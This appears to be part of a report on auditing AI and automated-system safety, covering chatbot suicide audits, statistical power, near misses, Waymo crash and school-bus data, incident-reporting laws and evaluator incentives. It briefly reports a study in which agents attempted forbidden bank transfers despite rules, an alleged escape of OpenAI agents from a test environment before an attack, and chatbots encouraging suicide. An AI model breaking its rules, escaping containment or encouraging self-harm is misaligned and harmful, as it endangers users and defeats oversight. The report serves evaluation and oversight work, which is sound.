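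A large user base will include many people who die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. More than 720,000 people die by suicide each year worldwide, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, or about 9 per 100,000. At that rate, about 80,000 of 900 million users would die by suicide each year. A person's use of ChatGPT before dying is therefore weak evidence that it contributed. Transcripts in which ChatGPT encouraged the suicide are much stronger evidence.

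National death statistics also cannot show whether a safeguard prevents deaths. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023. If chatbots contributed to 100 of those deaths and a safeguard had prevented half of them, the national total would have been lower by 50. But chance alone typically moves a count that size by about 220, its square root, and changes in the economy or in access to treatment could move it much further.

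### What it would take to measure a change in deaths

An auditor would have to follow people who use the chatbot. As a baseline, the auditor would first need the death rate among similar users before the safeguard was introduced. Comparing the same people before and after they talk to the chatbot would make almost any safeguard appear to work, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a month later without any help.

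The auditor also needs a stable denominator. Miles driven is the obvious choice for self-driving cars, but for chatbots it might be users, conversations or people who show signs of risk. The number of people who show signs of risk is the most relevant, but it depends on the company's classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 100,000 people, of whom 200 die within a year. A more sensitive version flags those people and 100,000 others at lower risk, of whom 20 die. The death rate among flagged users falls from 200 to 110 per 100,000, even though no lives were saved. To avoid this, the auditor should apply one fixed classifier to the conversations from both periods.

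The simplest way to get a comparison group is to give the safeguard to a randomly chosen half of users first. Often nobody knows whether a safeguard saves lives, though it would be wrong to withhold one that was known to. Companies already release many changes gradually. They could also compare two safeguards, such as displaying a crisis line's number and offering to connect the user to it.

Finally, the auditor has to follow everyone in both groups, including people who stop using the service. Some users may find a cautious chatbot frustrating and leave. Suppose each group has 100,000 people at risk and 20,000 of those with the safeguard leave.

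| | People | Deaths in a year | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 100,000 | 300 | 300 |
| With the safeguard, stayed | 80,000 | 180 | 225 |
| With the safeguard, left | 20,000 | 120 | 600 |
| With the safeguard, total | 100,000 | 300 | 300 |

The safeguard saved no lives on balance, though it seems to reduce the death rate by a quarter among the people who stayed. The people who left may have been at higher risk from the start, or they may have lost a source of support. The primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) notes that many people rely on chatbots as their main or only source of mental health support, and may benefit from doing so. An audit should therefore count every death in each group, not only those that followed a harmful reply.

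Existing research covers parts of this path. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines what chatbots do next when a user turns down a suggestion to seek help. The *Human-in-the-Loop* study examines a mental health chatbot that refers people at risk to clinicians, who can more easily follow up with them. A general chatbot has no clinicians to do that, so somebody would have to match its users with death records, under strict privacy rules.

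### How many deaths an audit needs

Rare events are hard to study because a low count can easily be luck. If each of $n$ people has a probability $p$ of dying, the chance that nobody dies is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with zero deaths is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

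Suppose a company follows 10,000 users for a year and none of them dies by suicide. By what statisticians call the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 30 per 100,000, which is twice the US rate of about 15 per 100,000. Even at the US rate, a group of that size would have no suicides in more than one year out of five.

Detecting a change takes more data. Suppose an auditor follows the same number of people for the same length of time before and after a safeguard takes effect. If deaths occur independently, the square root of a count has a standard deviation of about ½, however large the count is. The difference between the square roots of the before and after counts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71.

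The usual standard is a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. To meet it, the expected difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. If $\mu$ is the expected number of deaths before the safeguard and $r\mu$ the number after it,

$$\sqrt{\mu} - \sqrt{r\mu} = 2.8 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu = \frac{2.8^2}{2\,(1-\sqrt{r})^2}$$

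For a halving, $r$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ is about 46. For a fall of 20 percent, $r$ is 0.8 and $\mu$ is about 350. The last two columns of the table give the corresponding numbers of people, first at roughly the US rate and then at an invented rate for people who have told a chatbot about suicidal plans.

| Fall in deaths | Expected deaths before | Expected deaths after | People needed in each period, at 15 deaths per 100,000 a year | People needed in each period, at 300 per 100,000 |
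|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 23 | 310,000 | 15,000 |
| 20% | 350 | 280 | 2.3 million | 120,000 |
| 5% | 6,100 | 5,800 | 41 million | 2 million |

The 5 percent row may be the most realistic. If poor replies contribute to one in ten deaths among the people an auditor follows, a safeguard that prevents half of those deaths lowers the total by only 5 percent. The numbers are also minimums, because the formula leaves out the variation that arises when suicides cluster or rates change with the seasons.

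A small company could not run such an audit. OpenAI could probably find enough people, since its own figures imply that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. Finding out which of them had died would be harder.

### When an outer barrier prevents the harm

The main criticism of outcome audits is that a dangerous system can have a good record because something else prevented the harm. For example, a chatbot might encourage a user to harm themselves, but a relative comes home early and stops them. An auditor who counts only injuries would find nothing wrong with the chatbot.

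Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, studied this problem in a simulated bank. They told two open-weight models not to make any transfer over $1,000 or split a larger payment to get round the limit. The models then received ordinary-looking requests that would break these rules. Software blocked forbidden transfers in one version of the bank, but only recorded them and let them through in the other.

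Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules when it could only write, but it often broke them when it had tools. For requests that required some arithmetic first, Yu and colleagues report that it attempted a violation in 82 percent of runs and completed one in 41 percent. They conclude that the barrier stopped nearly half of the unsafe actions.

That conclusion does not follow, because the two rates come from different versions of the bank. The software blocked forbidden transfers in the runs that produced the 82 percent rate but not in the runs that produced the 41 percent rate, so blocking cannot explain the lower rate.

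The gap may even come from an arithmetic error. Yu and colleagues describe 50 runs for each type of request in each version, but report 100 runs for this comparison. If the 100 combines both versions, the 41 completed violations all occurred in the 50 runs that allowed them, a rate of 82 percent. The model would then have behaved the same way in both versions.

The blocked runs alone support the criticism. No forbidden transfer went through in them, so an auditor who looked only at account balances would have given a perfect score to a model that tried to break the rules about four times in five. The rates are specific to older models and to requests that Yu and colleagues designed as stress tests, and for Llama 3.1 they ranged from 12 to 85 percent depending on the type of request. But a bank that relied on the blocking software would want to know about the attempts, because one fault in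 that software could turn them all into losses.

### When to count near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a blocked transfer. Near misses matter most when the harm is too severe to wait for. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an annual risk as high as 26 percent, and no society should wait for more data of that kind before it acts.

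Counting attempts also reveals changes sooner. Suppose an agent attempts 2,000 dangerous actions a year and a barrier stops all but one in 1,000. The expected number of harmful events is two a year, but there is a 14 percent chance of none. If retraining halves the attempts, the expected number falls to one and the chance of none rises to 37 percent. An auditor would need decades to detect this improvement by counting harmful events, but only weeks by counting attempts.

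Warning signs are useful only if somebody looks for them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped a test environment in the weeks before they attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

Counts of attempts rise when an organisation looks harder for them, as counts of drug seizures and account bans do. They also fall when staff expect blame for reporting attempts, and they can include harmless events, such as researchers testing the system. An auditor should define an attempt before counting, divide the count by the number of tasks and check a sample by hand. Testing the barrier separately with planted violations also helps, because the expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that get through. Even if a barrier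 stopped all of 3,000 planted violations, up to one in 1,000 could still get past it, and real attempts may be more varied than planted ones.

Near misses deserve more weight the better they predict the harm. A blocked $2,000 transfer would certainly have broken the bank's rule. The connection between a poor reply and a suicide is much less certain, so a chatbot audit should count deaths wherever it can follow enough people. Hospital treatment for self-harm is a useful intermediate measure because it is more common than death and more closely linked to it than anything a chatbot writes.

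## Which evidence lies outside the evaluated organisation's control?

An auditor can count deaths or near misses only if somebody has recorded them, and often the only record belongs to the organisation under audit. A data source is independent if that organisation does not control how the data are collected, defined or published. Self-driving cars have better safety data than most AI systems, and there is strong evidence that the largest fleet crashes less often than human drivers. But the federal crash reports behind that evidence left out a danger to schoolchildren, which a school district found in video from its own buses.

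### Four parts of independence

A source can be independent in one respect and not in another, so it helps to ask four questions:

- Who collects the record?
- Who decides what counts as a case?
- Who holds the denominator, such as miles driven or number of users, that turns a count into a rate?
- Who can stop publication?

OpenAI is the answer to all four questions for the figures on suicidal conversations in ChatGPT. The Arizona medical examiner counted migrants' remains without depending on the Border Patrol, but the count could not show whether the journey had become more dangerous without a figure for how many people had crossed the desert.

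### Crash rates for self-driving cars

Waymo, the self-driving subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes its crash rates. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77:

$$1-\frac{0.67}{3.77} \approx 82\%$$

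Over the whole distance, that is about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It raises the injury rate because a federal study estimated that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes. These choices affect the result, but probably not enough to reverse it. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, for example, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74 percent.

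Waymo takes the data on its own crashes from reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to companies it names and covers crashes in which an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone or sends them to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. Crashes that only damage property go into a monthly report, usually if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

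Waymo therefore collects the record but does not decide what counts as a crash, and it can keep little of a report secret. Companies may request confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. The written account is a serious exception because it may be the only explanation of the crash.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so its data alone cannot be used to calculate crash rates.

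The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, made its own comparison from the same federal reports, but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company volunteers its mileage. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers removed duplicate reports and events that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. About 22 percent of 736 crashes on public roads met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers.

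For injury crashes alone, the IIHS found an 81 percent reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The two figures cover different periods, but their similarity suggests that Waymo did not get its result by selecting favourable cases. The comparison does not verify the mileage, which Waymo supplied for both figures.

Differences between robotaxis and ordinary cars also affect the comparison. According to TechSpot, Waymo's cars had no passengers for nearly half of their miles, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that an empty car has fewer people in it to injure. That cannot explain the whole gap, because Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who are at risk even when the car is empty. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The results therefore apply to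 the city driving that Waymo does, not to driving in general.

Insurance claims are a useful second source because people outside the company file them and have a financial reason to do so. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes research that the company did with Swiss Re, which insures insurers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance. The low number of injury claims may partly reflect luck, but the number expected without luck could plausibly be no higher than about seven, which would still be over 70 percent below the human figure.

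Liability claims leave out crashes in which nobody blames the robotaxi, and the mileage figures again came from Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for self-driving cars, also relies on Waymo's published mileage.

| Record | Who collects it | Who defines a case | Who holds the denominator | Who can stop publication |
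|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's crash rates | Waymo, under federal order | NHTSA defines a crash; Waymo selects those it compares | Waymo | Waymo, though NHTSA still publishes the crash reports |
| The IIHS study | Waymo and other companies, under federal order | IIHS | Waymo | IIHS |
| The insurance study | Claimants and insurers | Liability law and insurers' practice | Waymo | Waymo and Swiss Re |
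| Austin's bus cameras | The school district | Texas traffic law | Waymo | The school district |

### What Austin's bus cameras recorded

Texas drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out the stop sign on its side, because children may be crossing the road. Georgia has a similar rule. In autumn 2025, news media showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the prompt.

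The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check footage from its own buses, which have cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. The district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, said no bus driver had reported a problem with Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the footage showed that Waymo's cars had been passing stopped buses since the first week of classes in August.

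The Austin school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in a letter now in NHTSA's public file. In one of them, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Waymo's crash rates could not have revealed this. NHTSA's order covers only crashes that involve a physical impact, so a company need not report the traffic violations on the district's list. A Waymo car did strike a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

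The federal data did not cover the risk shown by these violations. The crash rates can still be accurate, because the violations were near misses at worst and a fleet can have few crashes while handling one dangerous situation badly. There is also no sign that harm moved, since nothing suggests that preventing other crashes made the cars more likely to pass buses.

The cameras filmed violations for about two months before anyone looked for Waymo's cars in the footage. They are also set up to catch vehicles that fail to stop, so the district's count doesn't show how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus and behaved correctly. Passing 24 stopped buses would be a 10 percent failure rate if the cars met 240, but 1 percent if they met 2,400. Waymo can probably work out how many stopped buses its cars met from their sensor records.

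### The recall and the incidents after it

In a letter on 5 November 2025, Waymo assured the district that software updates had fixed the problem. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter. Waymo updated the software again by 17 November and announced a recall in early December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools.

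Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect, which allowed a car stopped or stopping for a bus to set off again before the bus turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. All the cars had already received the new software when Waymo filed the report, so none had to go to a garage.

The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the district's total at 24 by mid-January, while Education Week (2026) reported 23. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, opened its own investigation on 23 January.

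NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

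The car's software had stopped correctly, and a person made the mistake. If the update made cars ask for help more often, some failures may have moved from the software to the remote staff, and a test of the software alone would miss them. Nobody has published the data that would show whether this happened.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not made its incident total public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so regulators, like companies, can withhold figures.

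The later incidents prove that the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The update came about three months into the school year, and much more time has passed since then. Waymo's fleet also drives more now. It covered more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, over half as many as in all earlier years combined. Most incidents could therefore come after the fix even if each car had become much less likely to pass a bus.

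Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation and the police to act on it, and schools were closed for much of the summer. The number of violations per stopped bus, before and after the update, would be far more informative, and NHTSA can ask for it.

### Sources for chatbots and AI agents

Several outside sources could help with other AI systems, but few of them record whether AI played a part.

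Coroners can establish how someone died without an AI company's help, but they need the person's phone or account to learn whether a chatbot contributed. In Britain, a coroner investigating a child's death can ask the communications regulator, Ofcom, to obtain information from online services, which partly solves this problem.

Poison centres log calls as they come in, so a cluster of cases can show up in their records long before it appears in death statistics. But they sort calls by substance, not by where the caller got the idea. In 2025, US doctors described a man who had poisoned himself by replacing table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not check what the chatbot had told him. Adding a question about AI advice to the standard call form would be a small change.

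Breach registers such as Japan's have a similar gap, because the victims usually have no idea which AI model the attacker used, if any.

Public incident databases record harm involving AI specifically. Editors at the non-profit AI Incident Database collect reports of harm and group those about the same event, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news. No AI company can stop either from publishing. But both depend heavily on news coverage, so a rise in entries may reflect more harm or more interest in AI. In early October 2025, such a database could have included the bus in Atlanta but not the ones in Austin, because nobody had yet watched the footage.

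Complaints and court records contain much more detail, including chat transcripts that companies would not otherwise release. They over-represent people who suspect that AI caused the harm and can find a lawyer, and a settlement may end a case before the evidence becomes public. Even when a court orders disclosure, the public may not see the evidence. In the copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, but only for use in the case.

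Users can also donate their conversations. The Allen Institute for AI offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to let it publish their conversations, and collected about a million. Researchers can use these without OpenAI's permission. But someone planning a fraud is unlikely to volunteer, and someone in despair may write differently if they know strangers will read it. Donated logs are therefore better for studying how a chatbot replies than for estimating how often people misuse it.

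Access to a company's own records would solve many of these problems, provided the company cannot choose the researchers or veto their findings. One model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers vetted by national regulators obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines to study certain risks. The company still collects the data, but it no longer decides alone who may analyse them.

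### Who sees the incident reports that new laws require?

Three recent laws require developers of the most capable AI models to report some incidents to a public authority.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
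| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, in force since August 2025 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

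None of these laws gives the public a right to read individual reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, though from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary. New York's office will also issue annual reports. EU authorities must protect confidential information, and the Act does not create a public register of incidents.

Confidentiality can make reports more candid. American pilots, for example, can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. But an outside evaluator can do little with a summary that lists only "four incidents", because they cannot check it against other records or tell whether two of the four were the same event.

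SB 53's definition is also narrow. It covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. The alleged escape of OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face attack would be reportable on its own only if it had physically hurt someone, although the rule on deception might apply.

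A suicide after conversations with a chatbot would normally fall outside SB 53 as well. From July 2027, another California law, SB 243, will require companies that offer companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This output metric will not show what happened to those users.

The EU's definition is broader and includes cases where an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, or serious damage to property or the environment. But reporting depends on the developer learning of the harm and accepting that its system contributed. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for those systems, in some cases until August 2028.

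The California law also lets members of the public submit reports. If enough people do, the state will have two lists of incidents and may be able to estimate from them how many incidents are on neither.

### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

Suppose a company lists 120 incidents involving its AI agent and a regulator gathers 90 from the public. Thirty incidents are on both lists, so together they contain 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 different incidents.

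The regulator has found 30 of the company's 120, which is a quarter. If it has also found a quarter of the incidents that the company missed, its 90 cases are a quarter of the total, and the total is 360. In general, with $n_1$ cases on one list, $n_2$ on the other and $m$ on both,

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{120 \times 90}{30} = 360$$

Half of the estimated incidents are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Chance alone would give the estimate here a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 270 to 440.

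That interval assumes that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. This is often false, because serious incidents attract everyone's attention. The next table shows 400 invented incidents.

| Type of incident | True number | Company's list | Regulator's list | On both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 | 100 |
| Minor | 300 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 300 |
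| All | 400 | 110 | 90 | 51 | 194 |

Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists works for serious and minor incidents separately, but gives less than half the true total when an analyst combines them. Both lists contain most of the serious incidents, so they overlap heavily, and the analyst wrongly concludes that few incidents are missing. Analysts cannot always separate incidents in this way, because they do not always know what makes some more visible than others. When two lists tend to catch the same cases, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

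The estimate can also be too high. People who complain to the company may not also complain to the regulator, which makes the overlap too small. The overlap is also too small if an analyst fails to recognise the same case on both lists. If the analyst spots only 20 of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 360 to 540.

Privacy protections make such failures more likely. NHTSA's public crash files give the month of a crash but not the day, and omit the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. These precautions are sensible but make it harder to match a crash with a police report or an insurance claim. The conflict between privacy and matching is sharper for chatbots, since a conversation about suicide is among the most private records a person can leave. One compromise is for a trusted body, such as a national statistics office, to match the full records confidentially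 and publish only the totals.

Matching the lists cannot reveal incidents that had no chance of reaching either one. For example, someone could misuse an open-weight model on a private computer without the developer or the regulator ever learning of it.

### When a source disappears

A source independent of the evaluated organisation may still depend on government funding. The US Arrestee Drug Abuse Monitoring programme interviewed people soon after their arrest and tested their urine, so researchers could compare what people admitted taking with the test results. The government ended the programme in 2014. Two years later, the government also ended the Heroin Domestic Monitor Program, which bought heroin on the street to track its price, purity and origin.

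Soliman and Hahn (2025), in *America's overdose blindspot*, argue that these closures left officials unable to see changes in the drug market until people died. They go too far in calling deaths the only thing left that anyone can truly measure, since seizure records and household surveys still exist. But researchers have found it harder to get access to the seizure databases, and the surveys miss many people with opioid problems. The programmes also ended just as fentanyl was spreading through the heroin supply, when information about purity would have been especially valuable. At its peak, the arrestee programme cost about $10 million a year.

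The arrestee data also depended on whom the police chose to arrest. If officers began to arrest more people for drug offences, the share of arrestees who tested positive could rise even if drug use had not changed.

Data on self-driving cars could disappear in the same way. Waymo can stop publishing its mileage at any time, and nobody outside the company could then calculate its crash rate. NHTSA's crash-reporting order expires in April 2028 unless the agency renews it. IIHS wants a national system that would cover both crashes and miles.

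Before June 2025, the order required companies to file a report every month even if they had nothing new to declare. Now they file only when they know of a qualifying crash, so a month without a report may mean that there were none or that a company failed to report one.

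## How do evaluators' incentives affect what they find?

Evaluators decide which records to check, how hard to look and what to publish, and their employers, clients or funders often prefer one answer. An evaluator can produce a misleading result without lying, by spending all their time on the tests that are counted. Economists have modeled this problem, and an experiment in India measured how much auditors' findings changed when the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them.

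### A worker with several tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples is teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. In the model, such pay can make teachers work harder, as its supporters expect, and also lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover, as its critics expect.

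The worker divides effort between the tasks, and each hour has a personal cost, such as tiredness. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2. The best bonus for each unit of task 1 is then

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of another hour on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ measures how much more tiring an hour on one task makes an hour on the other. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measurement is noisy ($\sigma_1^2$) and the worker dislikes uncertain pay ($r$). The second term in the numerator is the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus drives out. If it exceeds $B_1$, any bonus does more harm than good, even if the employer measures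 task 1 perfectly.

In an invented example, an AI company employs an evaluator who can either run standard safety tests, at one an hour, or search for harm that those tests don't cover. The company can count the tests but can't tell how hard the evaluator searched. Ten hours of testing reveal one fault and ten hours of searching reveal three. The evaluator's personal cost, in dollars, is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2 - 30(t_1+t_2)$$

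where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are weekly hours of testing and searching. The last term means that the evaluator likes the work up to a point and will do some of both without a bonus.

| Bonus per test | Hours of testing | Hours of searching | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| $6 | 28 | 16 | 7.6 |
| $15 | 40 | 10 | 7 |
| $30 | 60 | 0 | 6 |

With the largest bonus, the evaluator runs three times as many tests, works 50 percent longer and finds a quarter fewer faults. The formula also implies that a bonus would not help, because its numerator is negative when $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is ½ and an hour of searching is worth three times as much as an hour of testing. A small bonus could help if an hour of searching were worth less than twice as much as an hour of testing.

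Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential and takes time away from the measured one, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They also suggest giving the tasks to different people. The company could pay one team according to test results and another a fixed salary to search for harms the test doesn't measure.

But if running tests gives the evaluator ideas about where to search, $C_{12}$ can be negative in the model, and a bonus for testing then increases both testing and searching.

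Nobody in this example cheats. The same drift is likely wherever an organisation sets its own targets, as the Border Patrol did when it evaluated its rescue programme by budgets and meetings. The model does not cover companies that shop around for a lenient auditor, which was the main problem in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes apparently strict safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average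 for an audit, while a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

The researchers and the state regulator tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly selected 233 for the reform and left the other 240 under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

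- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

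Near the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. Those auditors had reported 93 percent of plants within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the rechecks found 41 percent within it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the rechecks, so the auditors probably invented many of their figures.

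Across all pollutants, audits under the old rules showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than rechecks did. The reform reduced that gap by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 points. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they gave plants worse readings when the plants weren't paying them, so the reform did not work by attracting more honest auditors.

The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The volume of waste water did not change, which suggests that plants did not lower their concentrations by adding water.

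A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had a history of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Honest auditing changed behaviour mainly where the regulator acted on the findings. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent where it was under one and a half times the limit.

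The share of readings that auditors reported as compliant was 15 percentage points lower under the reform, so an official who relied on the audit reports would have judged the reform a failure.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four parts, because every reformed plant got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test each part alone, and they argue that some parts would fail alone. For example, an auditor whose client can still dismiss them has a reason to stay lenient even if someone occasionally rechecks the work, and an auditor who gets a higher fee but is never rechecked can keep the money and invent the readings.

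The evidence is weaker for two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and rechecks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just as auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. The other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed that season. There are also tentative signs that auditors who had a client rechecked became more careful at plants under the old rules.

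Higher income alone does not explain the auditors' greater honesty, since firms working under both systems kept skewing their reports in favor of the plants that paid them. But the flat fee also covered the cost of taking readings, which the old price often did not, and nobody knows how much of the improvement came from that.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call this calculation far from definitive. Two years is also a short time, and the recheckers might have begun to collude with the auditors later.

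### Who evaluates AI models?

Developers do much of the testing of the models they sell. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, warn that this can encourage "safetywashing", or presenting an improvement in a model's abilities as an improvement in its safety. An employee who finds a serious fault the week before a release may delay the product. The model of several tasks also suggests that if managers judge a safety team by its scores on a fixed set of tests, the team has less reason to look for problems outside those tests.

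Outside evaluators include non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that philanthropists and AI companies pay for most of this work. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate each contract separately, usually under strict confidentiality, and sometimes the public doesn't learn who the evaluator was. Even an evaluator funded by philanthropists has to stay on good terms with the developer if it wants to see the next model before its release.

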